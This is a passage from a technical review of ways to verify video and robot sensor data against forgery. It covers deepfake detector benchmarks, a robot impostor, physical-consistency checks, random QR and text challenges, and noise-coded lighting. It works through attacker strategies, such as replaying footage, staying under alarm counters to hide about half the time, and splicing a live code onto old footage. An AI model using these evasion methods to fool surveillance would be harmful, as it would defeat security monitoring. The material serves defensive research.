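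Clips from newer generators are harder still to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven of these generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and tested nine detectors on them alongside 271 real clips. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++. The detector that had done best on an earlier benchmark fell from an AUC of 0.943 to 0.498, and the best on the new clips, GenD-PE, reached only 0.697. A detector called Effort scored 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means that when a real clip was paired with a fake one, it rated the real clip as more likely to be fake 86% of the time.

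Volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. They identified only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a real first frame. They called real clips fake almost as often (24.0%), so they probably could not tell these generated clips from real video. Three of the detectors still had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on the same generated clips, so the clips must contain traces that people cannot see.

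Shykula and colleagues then retrained GenD-PE on clips from one new generator at a time. The table shows its AUC on four commercial generators that were not in the training data, and its mean AUC over all ten test sets.

| Training clips | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.823 |
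| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.723 |

Training on HunyuanVideo clips greatly improved detection of Grok Imagine and Veo but did not help with Kling, and training on LTX clips lowered mean detection performance. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, but it is hard to predict which new data will fix it.

Other results also vary widely. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), a general video classifier averaged an AUC of about 0.52 over eleven generators. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 86% accurate on one generator outside its training data but did much worse on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. The best evidence that detectors can work on new generators is *EA-Swin* (2026), whose detector was 97.4%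 accurate on generators absent from its training data. Some traces clearly carry over from one generator to another, but the next generator may differ more from those in the training data than the ones tested did.

Compression can change a detector's results even when the generator stays the same. According to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024), ordinary JPEG compression makes detectors miss fakes, while JPEG AI, a newer format based on neural networks, makes them flag genuine pictures as fake.

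### RoboFake: a false face with no edited pixels

A forger could also avoid digital editing by making an unaltered recording of a physical impostor. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) describes a humanoid robot with a real person's face and a cloned voice sitting in front of a camera. Today's robot faces do not look human, so Chen and Xu could not test a convincing one. They instead used public footage of a robot that moves its lips in time with speech: 39 clips of the physical robot, and 13 in which a generator had synthesised the same robot speaking the same sentences.

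Chen and Xu set six deepfake detectors to flag 5% of real human frames. Three of the detectors flagged 97% to 100% of the physical robot's frames, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. Chen and Xu also put human clips through the same video processing as the robot clips. The detectors flagged 7% to 15% of those frames, so processing does not explain the high rates.

The detectors probably flagged the robot because its face did not look human, rather than because they found signs of digital forgery. When Chen and Xu hid everything except the face, three of the six detectors gave the physical robot a higher fake score than the synthesised one, although only the synthesised one was a digital fake. An unnatural face will become a less useful clue as robots become more realistic. Detection was also fragile, since JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the share of robot frames that the Effort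 detector flagged from almost 100% to 33%.

Chen and Xu also tried three liveness detectors, which developers train to recognise photographs, screens and masks in front of a camera. One small model flagged every frame of the physical robot, but it also flagged 14% of the human frames that had gone through the same processing. The other two missed every frame of one direct recording. Chen and Xu expect pulse to be a better cue, because silicone has no blood flow, but they did not test it. They also expect a capable robot to pass gesture challenges, because it does not have to render a picture.

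### Robot measurements and the laws of physics

Joint angles have to fit the mechanics of the robot, so a verifier can test the values themselves, even when they arrive in authenticated messages like the false telemetry that Shen and colleagues found. A verifier can make three such checks on the arm whose elbow stands at 42 degrees:

- **Limits.** If the elbow bends no further than 150 degrees, a reading of 170 is false. If its top speed is 90 degrees per second, it cannot go from 42 to 90 degrees in a tenth of a second.
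- **Position against velocity.** The change in angle should be close to the reported velocity multiplied by the time between readings. If the elbow moves from 42 to 42.5 degrees in a tenth of a second, its average velocity is 5 degrees per second, and a reported velocity of 20 contradicts this.
- **Correlation between joints.** When the arm reaches for a shelf, the elbow straightens as the shoulder rises. The verifier can learn this relationship from normal operation, predict the elbow's angle from the shoulder's, and flag a large difference.

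These checks require almost no extra resources and also detect faulty sensors, but they catch only careless forgers. A recording of an earlier movement passes all three checks, and a forger with a simulator of the arm can compute new movements that also pass.

A check that is harder for an attacker to pass compares the robot's reported movement with the view from its own camera. Xu, Deng and Zhang describe one in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*. Their software picks out distinctive points in recent frames, such as corners, and calculates their 3D positions. It then uses the robot's reported movement to predict where those points should appear in the next frame, and calculates the average error between the predictions and the real frame. In one simulation, an attacker gradually shifted a vehicle's reported position sideways, and the error rose to 132, above the alarm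 threshold of 40.

The same comparison can reveal a hidden obstacle. If an object disappears from the robot's list of obstacles while its points are still in the picture, the list is probably wrong. Xu and colleagues report that the system detected 99.5% of attacks, each within a tenth of a second. It detected none in fog, where it could not find stable points, and it raised false alarms at motorway speeds. They tested false positions only in simulation, and their attacker changed the robot's internal data but not the camera feed. An attacker who controls the whole device could forge both to match.

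### Can a forger learn the same statistics?

Michael and colleagues argue that passive detection will eventually fail. A detector has to rely on what natural video looks like, and a forger can learn this from the same public footage. Once a detector uses some statistic to tell real video from fake, the forger can adjust the generator until the difference disappears. Michael and colleagues therefore want the verifier to have information that the forger lacks.

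The copied sensor fingerprints are a clear example of this process. Chandra and colleagues restricted access to their collection in case forgers used it to learn how to evade detectors. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their image detector on fakes that other researchers had subtly altered to mislead detectors. The strongest alteration lowered its AUC from 0.969 to 0.695, even though the researchers had designed them all against other detectors.

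The poor results on new generators support the objection less than they appear to. Shykula and colleagues used ordinary commercial and open-source generators and did not try to evade detection, and retraining the detectors recovered much of the lost accuracy. Their results show that detectors go out of date, but not that forgers have removed every trace.

Defenders of passive detection reply that detectors are easy to combine and retrain. Miyachi and Uys provide the best evidence for this, but they work for the detection company BitMind and were testing their own product. Their image detector averages four networks, each of which failed badly on at least one kind of fake. One had an AUC of only 0.211 on a set of face swaps. The combined detector had an AUC of at least 0.85 on all 31 kinds, but its overall AUC was only slightly higher than the best single network's (0.934 against 0.922).

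Retraining helped more. BitMind's video detector from November 2025 had an AUC of 0.864 on clips from newer generators. The January 2026 version reached 0.904 and the April version 0.936. The later versions had trained on other clips from some of the same generators, so this is evidence that a detector can catch up quickly, but it doesn't show that the detector would work on the next generator before being retrained.

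The reply is much weaker when false alarms must be rare. On the videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April version had a respectable AUC of 0.822, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it caught only 24% of the fakes. A control room that ran such a check every minute would get about 14 false alarms a day from each camera and miss about three out of four forged clips. Large detectors are also slow. Chen and Xu found that Effort needed 451 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, while a camera filming at 30 frames per second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

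These limits are acceptable for a social media platform, which can miss many fakes today and remove some of them after the next update, but not for a bank, which a forger needs to deceive only once. The forger can also test the forgery on publicly available detectors first. A bank therefore has good reason to stop a payment and investigate if a passive detector raises an alarm, but not to approve a payment just because the detector raises none.

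## Showing random codes in the camera's view

A loop of genuine footage has no flaws for a detector to find, but it can only show what was in front of the camera when it was recorded. A verifier can therefore expose the loop by changing the scene unpredictably. Valente and Cárdenas built a system that puts a screen in the camera's view, shows a new random string on it every few seconds, and checks that the same string appears in the returned video.

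The method borrows the random number used as a challenge in remote attestation, but the verifier shows it on a screen in the room instead of sending it to the device. The camera films the screen along with everything else, so it needs no new software or secret key. The method therefore suits old cameras that cannot sign their footage.

### What the verifier has to trust

For the camera outside the vault, each check has four steps:

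1. The verifier generates a random string and sends it to a screen in the corridor.
2. The camera films the corridor with the screen in view.
3. The video travels to the control centre.
4. The verifier reads the string in the video and compares it with the one it sent.

Only the verifier has to be trusted. The check still works even if the camera, its secret keys and the control station are all compromised. To check stored footage later, the verifier also needs a trusted clock and its log of past strings. The log can be kept in an ordinary database if the verifier signs each entry.

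An attacker who steals the camera's key can put a valid signature on last week's footage, but that footage will still show last week's codes. If someone turns the camera to face another wall, the codes disappear from view. An attacker who also controls the screen showing the codes is much harder to catch.

The owner has to add only two devices, the screen and the verifier's computer, but that computer must be able to read the video. Valente and Cárdenas used a popular wireless camera bought in 2015, whose maker did not let Linux programs access the raw feed. They accessed it through a weakness in the video recorder that would also have given an attacker full control of the feed, and they reported the weakness.

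### Why a blinking lamp is not enough

If the verifier replaces the screen with a seemingly simpler device, a lamp switched on and off at random, an attacker who controls the camera needs only two saved pictures, one with the lamp on and one with it off. The attacker can then show whichever matches the lamp at that moment. A longer or less regular sequence doesn't help, because each picture still has to match only one of two states.

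There must therefore be far more possible challenges than pictures an attacker could save. A lamp gives one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice. A random character chosen from 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits has 62 possible values, which is log<sub>2</sub>(62) ≈ 5.95 bits. Fifty such characters give about 298 bits, or 4 × 10<sup>89</sup> possible strings. If the screen shows a new string every three seconds, an attacker who records them all for a year will have about 10.5 million. The chance that the next string is among them is about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>82</sup>.

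Valente and Cárdenas tested strings of 50 to 300 characters, but 16 characters would be enough to protect against replay. With a string of that length, the chance of a match after a year of recording would still be less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

### QR codes and plain text

The screen can show the string as a QR code, a square grid of black and white cells, or as ordinary text. A QR code is more compact. In one example, the code took up 195 × 195 pixels and the text took up 1,772 × 113, about five times the area. Valente and Cárdenas give the capacity of a QR code as 4,296 characters, but according to OnBarcode's *QR Code Barcode FAQ*, that limit applies to capital letters, digits and a few symbols. Strings that mix capital and small letters need a different encoding, which holds up to 2,953 characters. Both limits are far above what a challenge needs.

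A QR code also contains extra data for correcting small errors, so a scanner returns either the whole string or nothing. Reading text requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies letters in a picture and usually gets some wrong.

Valente and Cárdenas showed 100 strings of each length on a screen and filmed them. Many QR codes were unreadable in the raw picture, so the software also made two black-and-white versions, each with a different brightness cutoff, and kept the best result.

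| Characters in the string | QR codes read, raw picture | QR codes read, best of three versions | Text accuracy, grey picture | Text accuracy, best of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 99% | 86.00% | 89.44% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 83.14% | 92.86% |
| 150 | 94% | 97% | 86.13% | 88.95% |
| 200 | 90% | 100% | 84.10% | 88.96% |
| 250 | 70% | 90% | 87.79% | 90.93% |
| 300 | 76% | 94% | 89.23% | 93.09% |

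The QR figures are the share of codes that the software read completely, while the text figures are the average of (l − D)/l. Here l is the length of the string and D is the edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the software's reading into the correct string. An accuracy of 89.44% on a 50-character string means about five errors. If the errors were independent, the software would read fewer than 1 string in 200 perfectly. A verifier can therefore require an exact match for a QR code but has to accept a close match for text.

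The high QR rates depend on carefully adjusting the brightness threshold. In one frame, the code was readable with the threshold at 70 but not at 75, and two standard methods of choosing the threshold automatically also failed. The 250-character codes needed different thresholds from the rest. In a corridor with windows, where the light changes all day, the software would probably have to try many more thresholds.

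### The alarm rule for QR codes

Each check of a QR code has three possible results. If the software reads the right string, the check passes. If it reads a different string, the verifier raises an alarm at once. This is reasonable because Valente and Cárdenas had the software read more than 86,000 generated codes and it never returned the wrong text. If the software can't read the code at all, the cause may be an attack or just a reflection on the screen, so the verifier adds one to a counter. Each correct reading subtracts one, and the alarm sounds when the counter reaches four.

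The verifier also has to match each picture to the string it should show. If the video normally arrives four seconds late, it will show the previous string and look like a replay. The verifier can allow for the usual delay, but any extra allowance gives an attacker more time.

In the tests without an attack, the software never failed on more than two codes in a row, so there were no false alarms. But the tests covered only 600 codes, or half an hour at one code every three seconds. A camera that runs all day would film 28,800. If the software failed on 1% of codes at random, the counter would reach four and raise a false alarm about once in nine years. If it failed on 6%, as it did with 300-character strings, this would happen about every two and a half days. Real failures also tend to come in runs, since a person who stops in front of the screen can block several codes in succession.

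### The cumulative sum for text

For text, the verifier keeps a running score of errors:

S<sub>k</sub> = max(0, S<sub>k−1</sub> + e<sub>k</sub> − d)

The score S starts at zero, e<sub>k</sub> is the error in string k, and d is an allowance for ordinary reading errors. The allowance should be slightly larger than the average error when there is no attack, so the score keeps falling back to zero. Valente and Cárdenas set d to 8 and the alarm threshold to 15.

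These numbers make sense only if e and d are in the same unit. The paper defines the error as a number of edits but reports its attack results as percentages. With 100-character strings the two are equal, because one edit is 1% of the string. The average error at that length was 7.14, just below the allowance of 8, so the rule works as intended.

Suppose the software makes 7, 10 and 6 errors in three genuine strings:

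- After the first string, the score is max(0, 0 + 7 − 8) = 0.
- After the second, it is 0 + 10 − 8 = 2.
- After the third, it is 2 + 6 − 8 = 0.

An attacker then switches to old footage. The string in that footage is unrelated to the current one, and the edit distance between them is about 85. The score jumps to 0 + 85 − 8 = 77, far above 15, and the alarm sounds on the first false picture.

The same settings cause false alarms at other string lengths. If e is a percentage, the average error for 50-character strings is 10.56, so the score would rise by about 2.6 per string and pass 15 on the sixth, causing a false alarm after 18 seconds. If e is a number of edits, a 300-character string has about 21 errors on average, and the score passes 15 on the second string. Installers therefore have to measure the normal error on site and choose d to match.

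### Replay and timing tests

In the simplest test, the attacker controlled the feed but didn't know about the challenges. From step 70 on, the attacker showed the verifier the footage from step 1. The alarm sounded immediately with both kinds of challenge. With text, accuracy fell from about 89% to 3.67%. With QR codes, the software read an old string, which is enough by itself to raise an alarm.

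The second attacker knew the alarm rules and tried to stay just within them, which partly worked with QR codes. The attacker sent three pictures in a row with unreadable codes and stopped before a fourth could set off the alarm. Because the screen changed every three seconds, this hid what was happening in the corridor for about nine seconds.

The attacker then has to let three genuine pictures through to bring the counter back to zero before starting again. If the pattern continues, the feed is false for nine seconds in every 18. In an hour, the attacker could hide 200 separate periods, 30 minutes in total.

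A faster refresh shortens each hidden period but does not change the share:

| New code every | Alarm on unreadable code number | Longest hidden period | Share of time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4 | 9 seconds | 50% |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 6 seconds | 50% |
| 1 second | 4 | 3 seconds | 50% |
| 1 second | 3 | 2 seconds | 50% |

Valente and Cárdenas say a two-second limit is achievable, which requires both the faster refresh and the stricter alarm. Their software reads QR codes fast enough for this, taking an average of 92 to 171 milliseconds per code.

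The length of each hidden period usually matters more to an intruder than the total share of time hidden. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than 13 metres in nine seconds, enough to cross most corridors unseen, but only three metres in two seconds. An intruder who is still in view when the genuine picture returns is exposed, even if they were hidden half the time. The share matters more if the attacker can work in short bursts from somewhere just out of view.

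The refresh interval also determines how old a picture can be and still pass the checks. An attacker can freeze the first picture that contains a new code and show it until the next code appears. Every check then succeeds, even though the picture may be up to three seconds old.

To reduce the share as well, the verifier has to make the counter fall more slowly. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues worked out that an attacker trying to stay undetected by a cumulative sum can use up the whole threshold once, and after that can add only the allowance d at each step. The same reasoning applies to the QR counter. An unreadable code adds one and a readable code subtracts one, so an attacker can stay undetected indefinitely with equal numbers of each. If a readable code subtracted only 0.1, the attacker could hide no more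 than about 9% of the time in the long run.

The slower counter would also tolerate fewer unreadable codes when there is no tampering. With 1% of codes unreadable, it would still normally stay near zero. With 10% unreadable, as in the test with 250-character strings, it would drift upwards and keep raising false alarms.

Detection rates don't help in choosing between such rules, because none of them detects an attacker who always stays below its threshold. Urbina and colleagues instead compare the damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. They tried this on a water treatment testbed, where an attacker falsified the reported level in a tank to make it overflow. A cumulative sum prevented any spill, with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. A rule that judged each reading separately could prevent a spill only with a threshold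 so low that it caused many false alarms. For a camera, the equivalent damage would be how many seconds of corridor footage the attacker can hide.

Under the text rule, a knowledgeable attacker can cause up to 23 errors in a single string without an alarm when the score is zero, but after that can average only 8 per string, which is close to the normal number. Valente and Cárdenas found that the attacker could not get even one false picture past the check, because an old string causes about 85 errors and a covered one about 100. But a guard who walks in front of the screen at the wrong moment will also set off the alarm. Text is therefore better suited to a locked room where nobody should be, and QR codes to a corridor that people use.

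### Distance, daylight and passers-by

The method works only while the camera can see the code, as *Physical Integrity Attack Detection of Surveillance Camera with Deep Learning* (2019) points out. Distance is the most obvious difficulty, because an object's area in the picture shrinks with the square of its distance. *BLINDSPOT* (2025), which describes a way for bystanders to signal their privacy wishes to nearby cameras, reports that a small light covered 400 pixels at one metre and estimates that it would cover four at ten metres. A QR code that is 200 pixels wide at two metres is 40 pixels wide at ten, so even in a fairly simple code each cell is little more than a pixel wide.

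A larger screen or a simpler code increases the range. Shahid and Roy (2023), in *Is this my president speaking?*, placed a phone-sized screen beside a speaker so that anyone filming the speech would also record its changing QR codes. A code three inches wide was readable from more than 20 feet (about six metres). Each message was 666 bytes long. Because dense codes are harder to read, they designed the system to split a message into several simpler codes and show them in quicker succession. A 50-character challenge needs only a fraction of that data, so it can fit in a single code with large cells.

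Outdoors, only top-of-the-line LED displays are big and sharp enough to show QR codes, according to Valente and Cárdenas. Cheaper displays may have to show text instead, so the choice of screen can also determine which alarm rule the verifier uses.

In public places, people may be suspicious of a screen full of random characters. Valente and Cárdenas suggest blending the QR code with a picture, or using codes that contain a saying or the definition of a word, so that anyone who scans one finds something intelligible. Sayings would weaken the check, because a collection of 10,000 gives only about 13 bits per challenge. If the screen showed one every three seconds, an attacker would record about 94% of the collection in a day. Adding a random string after each saying would solve this.

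One alternative needs no screen or power at all. Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Moiré Video Authentication*, designed a flat badge with two layers of fine parallel lines about a millimetre apart. The lines have slightly different spacing, 0.508 and 0.52 millimetres, and together they produce a pattern of broad stripes about 22 millimetres wide. When the camera or the badge moves sideways, the stripes shift in proportion to the badge's movement across the picture:

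Δφ = ± (2πg / (p f)) × Δu

Here Δφ is the shift of the stripes, g the gap between the layers, p the spacing of the rear lines, f the focal length of the camera, and Δu the badge's sideways movement in the picture, after software has removed the effect of any camera rotation. The distance between camera and badge cancels out, and the verifier does not need to know g, p or f because they stay constant. It only has to check that Δφ and Δu are strongly correlated. In genuine video the correlation should be close to 1. Qing and colleagues found markedly lower correlations in AI-generated videos, whose stripes looked plausible but did not move correctly.

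The badge defends against synthetic video but does not replace a random code. Old footage of a real badge also passes the test, so a pass does not show that the footage is recent. The badge also requires movement, which a fixed camera watching an empty corridor will not see. The 87 real test videos covered distances of about one to three metres, and only 4 of the 29 scenes were outdoors.

### The parts of the scene the code does not cover

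A correct code is direct evidence only about the part of the picture that contains it. A code of 200 × 200 pixels in a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 takes up about 2% of the picture. An attacker could leave that part live and replace the rest with old footage without triggering either alarm rule. Pasting the current code onto false footage in this way is the main attack that the follow-up paper, *Improving the security of visual challenges* (2019), tries to detect.

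The codes could instead depend on what is happening in the scene. *WordSig* (Critch, 2022) proposed that speakers sign their own words and display the signatures as a stream of QR codes. Each code contains the words from the current two seconds and a signature for the previous ones, so a viewer can check whether the speech matches the signed words. Shahid and Roy's codes contain signed measurements of the sound, and their system identified altered speech with 94.4% accuracy. With either system, a forger who changes what the speaker says also has to forge the signature.

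This protects only the signed content. Critch describes a police chief who points to the man beside her and says "This man is not a fugitive". A forger could replace the man with somebody else, and the signature on her words would still be valid. Critch suggests that she say the man's name. An empty corridor has no speech to sign, so the verifier can only choose the screen's position carefully. If the screen is next to the vault door, people approaching the door will probably pass in front of the code or close to it, which makes a clean splice harder. Additional screens would protect more of the picture, but an attacker could still alter the areas between them.

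## Hiding a code in the lighting

A screen of random codes protects only the part of the picture where it appears. A lamp lights most of a room, so a verifier who hides the code in the lighting can check much more of the scene. In noise-coded illumination, which Michael and colleagues developed mainly at Cornell University, lamps flicker very slightly in a secret random pattern. Every surface that reflects the light flickers with it, and any camera in the room records the flicker.

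The method is meant for press conferences, interviews and other public events, where the organiser controls the lights but strangers film. If one of those strangers later publishes an altered clip, the organiser can check it without the original recording.

### Recovering the code from one pixel

Suppose a fixed camera films a still room under a single lamp, and one pixel of the video shows a point on the wall. The brightness of that pixel in frame t is

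y(t) = (l + c(t)) r + n(t)

Here l is the lamp's normal brightness, and c(t) is the small amount that the code adds or subtracts in that frame. The coefficient r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the pixel, which depends on the wall's colour and on its distance and angle from the lamp. The last term, n(t), is random noise.

The verifier knows the code and wants to find r. To do so, the verifier multiplies the brightness in each frame by the code value for that frame and adds up the results:

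Σ c(t) y(t) = l r Σ c(t) + r Σ c(t)² + Σ c(t) n(t)

The code values add up to zero, so the first term on the right disappears. The noise is unrelated to the code, so the products in the last term are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel out. This leaves the middle term, and dividing by Σ c(t)² gives

r ≈ Σ c(t) y(t) / Σ c(t)²

Suppose a lamp has a brightness of 100, a wall has r = 0.5, and the code over four frames is +2, −1, +1 and −2. Without noise, the pixel values would be 51, 49.5, 50.5 and 49. The table shows the calculation with a little noise added, first using the right stretch of code and then using a stretch from another time.

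| Frame | Pixel brightness | Right code | Product | Code from another time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 | +2 | 102.2 | +1 | 51.1 |
| 2 | 49.4 | −1 | −49.4 | +2 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 50.4 | +1 | 50.4 | −2 | −100.8 |
| 4 | 49.0 | −2 | −98.0 | −1 | −49.0 |
| Sum | | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The squares of the code values add up to 10 in both cases, so the right code gives 5.2 / 10 = 0.52, close to the true value of 0.5, while the other gives 0.01. The verifier can also use a strong match to determine when the camera recorded the frames. If a forger covers the wall with a grey patch that has a constant brightness of 50, even the right code gives exactly zero.

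Real footage needs many more frames because the code is often weaker than the noise. Michael and colleagues predict how clearly r will stand out with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = √(M w) × RMS(c) × r / σ

Here w is the number of frames, M is the number of neighbouring pixels that the verifier averages, RMS(c) is the typical size of the code's fluctuations, and σ is the noise in one pixel of one frame. Most of their experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames per second, and averaged blocks of four pixels. Suppose the code typically changes a pixel by half a brightness level, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the noise is two levels. In one pixel of one frame, the signal is a quarter as strong as the noise. Over 450 frames and four pixels, it is √(450 × 4) × 0.25, or about 10.6, times as strong.

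### Code images

Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a code image, which shows the room as if only the coded lamp lit it. Sunlight and ordinary ceiling lights do not appear because their brightness does not follow the code.

An organiser can also give several lamps different codes. If the codes are uncorrelated, multiplying one by another and adding the results gives zero, as it would for the two stretches of code in the table. The verifier can then recover a separate code image for each lamp from the same video.

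Michael and colleagues tried this in a conference room with a coded LED lamp on the left and a coded monitor on the right. In the ordinary video, a ceiling light almost hid the shadow that the lamp cast behind a person's head, but the shadow was obvious in the lamp's code image. The researchers then edited a stuffed animal onto the table. In the code images, the animal reflected no light from the lamp or the monitor and cast no shadow.

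Most inserted objects appear black in the code image, but so do genuine objects that are dark or in shadow. An analyst therefore has to compare it with the ordinary frame. A black patch is suspicious if the same object looks bright in the frame and faces the coded lamp.

### Finding cuts and changes of speed

To find out when a camera recorded a video, the verifier averages each frame into a single brightness value and searches for the stretch of code that best matches those values. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so averaging them removes nearly all the noise. The search works even if the code changes the average pixel by less than one brightness level.

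An edited video may match different parts of the code at different points. The verifier can show this in an alignment matrix, a chart with video time on one axis and code time on the other. Each cell shows how well the video and the code match at those two times. An unedited video produces an unbroken diagonal line because the video and the code advance at the same rate.

| Change to the video | Result |
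|---|---|
| Someone cuts out two seconds | The diagonal jumps by two seconds |
| Someone rearranges the clips | Pieces of the diagonal are out of order |
| Someone slows a clip to 60% of its speed | The line rises by 0.6 seconds of code per second of video |
| Someone inserts an object | The diagonal is unbroken, but the code image has a black patch |
| Someone replays old footage | The diagonal matches an earlier time |
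| Someone freezes the picture | There is no diagonal, because the brightness never changes |

Michael and colleagues tested cuts, rearranged clips, speed changes and inserted objects. The results for replayed and frozen footage follow from the same equations.

Their most convincing example is a staged television interview with three cameras. The interviewee expressed concern about fake videos in political campaigns. The researchers replaced the answers with remarks from an earlier sound check, so that the interviewee seemed to encourage them. The alignment matrix showed that the answers were recorded before the questions. Every frame was genuine, so a passive detector would have had little to find.

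The matrix also exposes warp cuts, in which software hides a jump by generating a few frames to join the two sides. A speed change of less than about 5% often shows up as a change in the slope of the line. For larger changes, the verifier first finds the speed by comparing the frequencies in the video with stretched and compressed versions of the code, and then looks for the time.

### A flicker that cameras record and people miss

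Michael and colleagues limited the code to frequencies between 2 and 9 hertz (cycles per second). A camera that films at 24 frames per second can reliably record only flicker slower than 12 hertz. Very slow changes could trigger the camera's automatic exposure, which would adjust the brightness and disturb the code.

Each code is a sum of many waves with random timing. A ten-second stretch has room for about 70 separate frequencies in this range, 0.1 hertz apart. With two lamps, each lamp gets about half of them. The software assigns them in random order, so a forger can't recognise a code by looking for evenly spaced frequencies. It also keeps the sum of the codes independent of the number of lamps, so a forger can't count the codes from how the brightness changes over time.

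People are quite sensitive to flicker at these frequencies. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) warns that changing a light's brightness at 15 hertz or below is highly noticeable, can cause discomfort, and poses a risk to people with photosensitive epilepsy. Michael and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the changes small and making the waves weakest at the frequencies people notice most. But according to their formula, halving the strength of the code means the verifier needs four times as many frames for an equally clear result.

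Kawachi and colleagues change the light's colour composition instead of its brightness. Their prototype combines ten types of LED to make two kinds of white light that look the same to people but slightly different to a camera. Switching between them can transmit 128 bits in ten seconds, enough to encode a place and a time. Their software averages the changes over the whole picture, so the message alone doesn't show where someone has inserted an object. The approach also needs special lamps, whereas noise-coded illumination can use ordinary ones.

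Michael and colleagues used computer and television screens, which needed only software, and an LED lamp that cost less than $50 and produced up to 28,000 lumens. Many modern lamps have a dimming input to which a small controller can send the code, but a filter in this lamp removed any change faster than about one hertz. After the researchers modified the filter and bypassed another part of the dimming circuit, the lamp could follow changes faster than 100 hertz. They consider this a simple change for a manufacturer, but a venue could not just plug a controller into its existing lights.

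### Tests in real rooms and outdoors

Michael and colleagues tested the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a conference room and an outdoor scene. One was a hackathon with an audience of more than 100 people, who did not notice the flicker. This is good evidence that the lamps don't distract people who have no reason to look for a flicker, but we can't infer much from it about the risk to someone with photosensitive epilepsy.

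The timing check also worked on videos that had been uploaded to YouTube and Reddit, which both compress uploads. It found that someone had slowed one clip to 60% of its original speed, and it detected a brief acceleration and two warp cuts in other clips. Under extreme compression, code images deteriorate sooner than the timing check does, because each part of a code image depends on only a few pixels.

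Sunlight also weakens the method. Light arrives in random packets, so brighter light brings more noise. If this randomness causes most of the noise, 100 times as much sunlight produces ten times as much noise, and the verifier needs 100 times as many frames to compensate. In the outdoor test, the researchers couldn't find the right stretch of code by averaging the whole frame. They then divided the picture into patches and gave more weight to those where the code was clearest, such as shaded areas and surfaces facing away from the sun. This let them find the right time and recover a code image from a handheld phone video.

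Movement is a problem because the calculation assumes that a pixel shows the same thing throughout the window. The researchers steady the picture with software, then subtract large changes in brightness, leaving mainly the small flicker. When they compute a code image for a given moment, they also give less weight to frames in which the pixel looks different from how it does at that moment. A change of 5% of the brightness scale reduces the weight to about 0.61, and 15% reduces it to about 0.01. This prevents a moving hand from smearing the code image, but leaves fewer useful frames and therefore more noise. Constant movement that the software can't track remains a limitation.

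Other parts of a scene may contain no code. Very dark surfaces and areas that no coded lamp reaches don't reflect enough of the flicker. Overexposed areas don't show it either, because a pixel already at its maximum can't get brighter.

The measurements focus on how these conditions affect the strength of the code, not on how often an analyst would miss a forgery or accuse an honest person. Michael and colleagues want a human analyst to weigh the results alongside other evidence, and they do not guarantee that the method will detect every manipulation. This approach is reasonable for a disputed interview, where the analyst has time, but control room operators would need to know the false alarm rate before relying on an automatic version.

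The evidence also comes only from the inventors. Since Michael and colleagues posted their paper on 30 July 2025, no other group appears to have published a replication or an attack, and no venue appears to have announced that it uses the method.

An organiser could instead record the whole event and compare any suspicious clip with that recording. The recording would show what was said, whereas a code in the lighting cannot recover words that someone has cut out. But the organiser would need enough cameras to cover the room and somewhere to store the footage, and would have to match clips filmed from different positions. A few coded lamps can cover a large space for years at little cost.

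### What a forger who knows the code must still fake

A secret code in the lighting gives the verifier an advantage that Michael and colleagues call an information asymmetry. The verifier can use the code to calculate how the brightness should change in each frame, but a forger who doesn't know the code can't tell which fakes would pass. Passive detectors lack this advantage because they learn from public footage, which forgers can learn from too.

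Michael and colleagues argue that the code makes forgery harder even for someone who has stolen it, because a convincing ordinary picture is no longer enough. In the conference room, the stuffed animal would also have to look right under the LED lamp alone and under the monitor alone, with the correct shadows in each case. A secret message in the light would not give this protection once the forger could read it.

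This is a sound argument that the task is harder, but it doesn't show how much harder. Michael and colleagues simulated coded scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program that can trace light through a virtual room. A forger with the codes and an accurate 3D model of the room could in principle do the same. Qing and colleagues also used Blender to reproduce the moving stripes of their moiré badge. Such checks may catch video generators that imitate the appearance of light but miss forgeries made with software that calculates how light behaves.

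A forger may also try to estimate the code from the footage. Averaging a whole frame removes most of the noise for the forger as well as the verifier, so a single lamp's code may not stay secret for long. Several lamps give better protection because the average contains a mixture of codes that the forger has to separate. Michael and colleagues tried several attacks that relied on knowledge of the method, and found that the attacks tended to leave detectable traces. Small errors in the estimated code either left remnants of the original picture or made the false content inconsistent with the rest of the scene. They acknowledge that other attacks may work better, and that venues still need a safe way to manage access to the codes.

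On a surveillance camera, coded lighting has the same weakness as a blinking lamp, because an attacker who controls the camera can see the current flicker and try to copy it onto old footage. This would be easiest in an empty corridor with one lamp, where there are no moving people or separate sets of shadows to match. The method is better suited to its original purpose of checking public recordings than to protecting a live feed from such an attacker.

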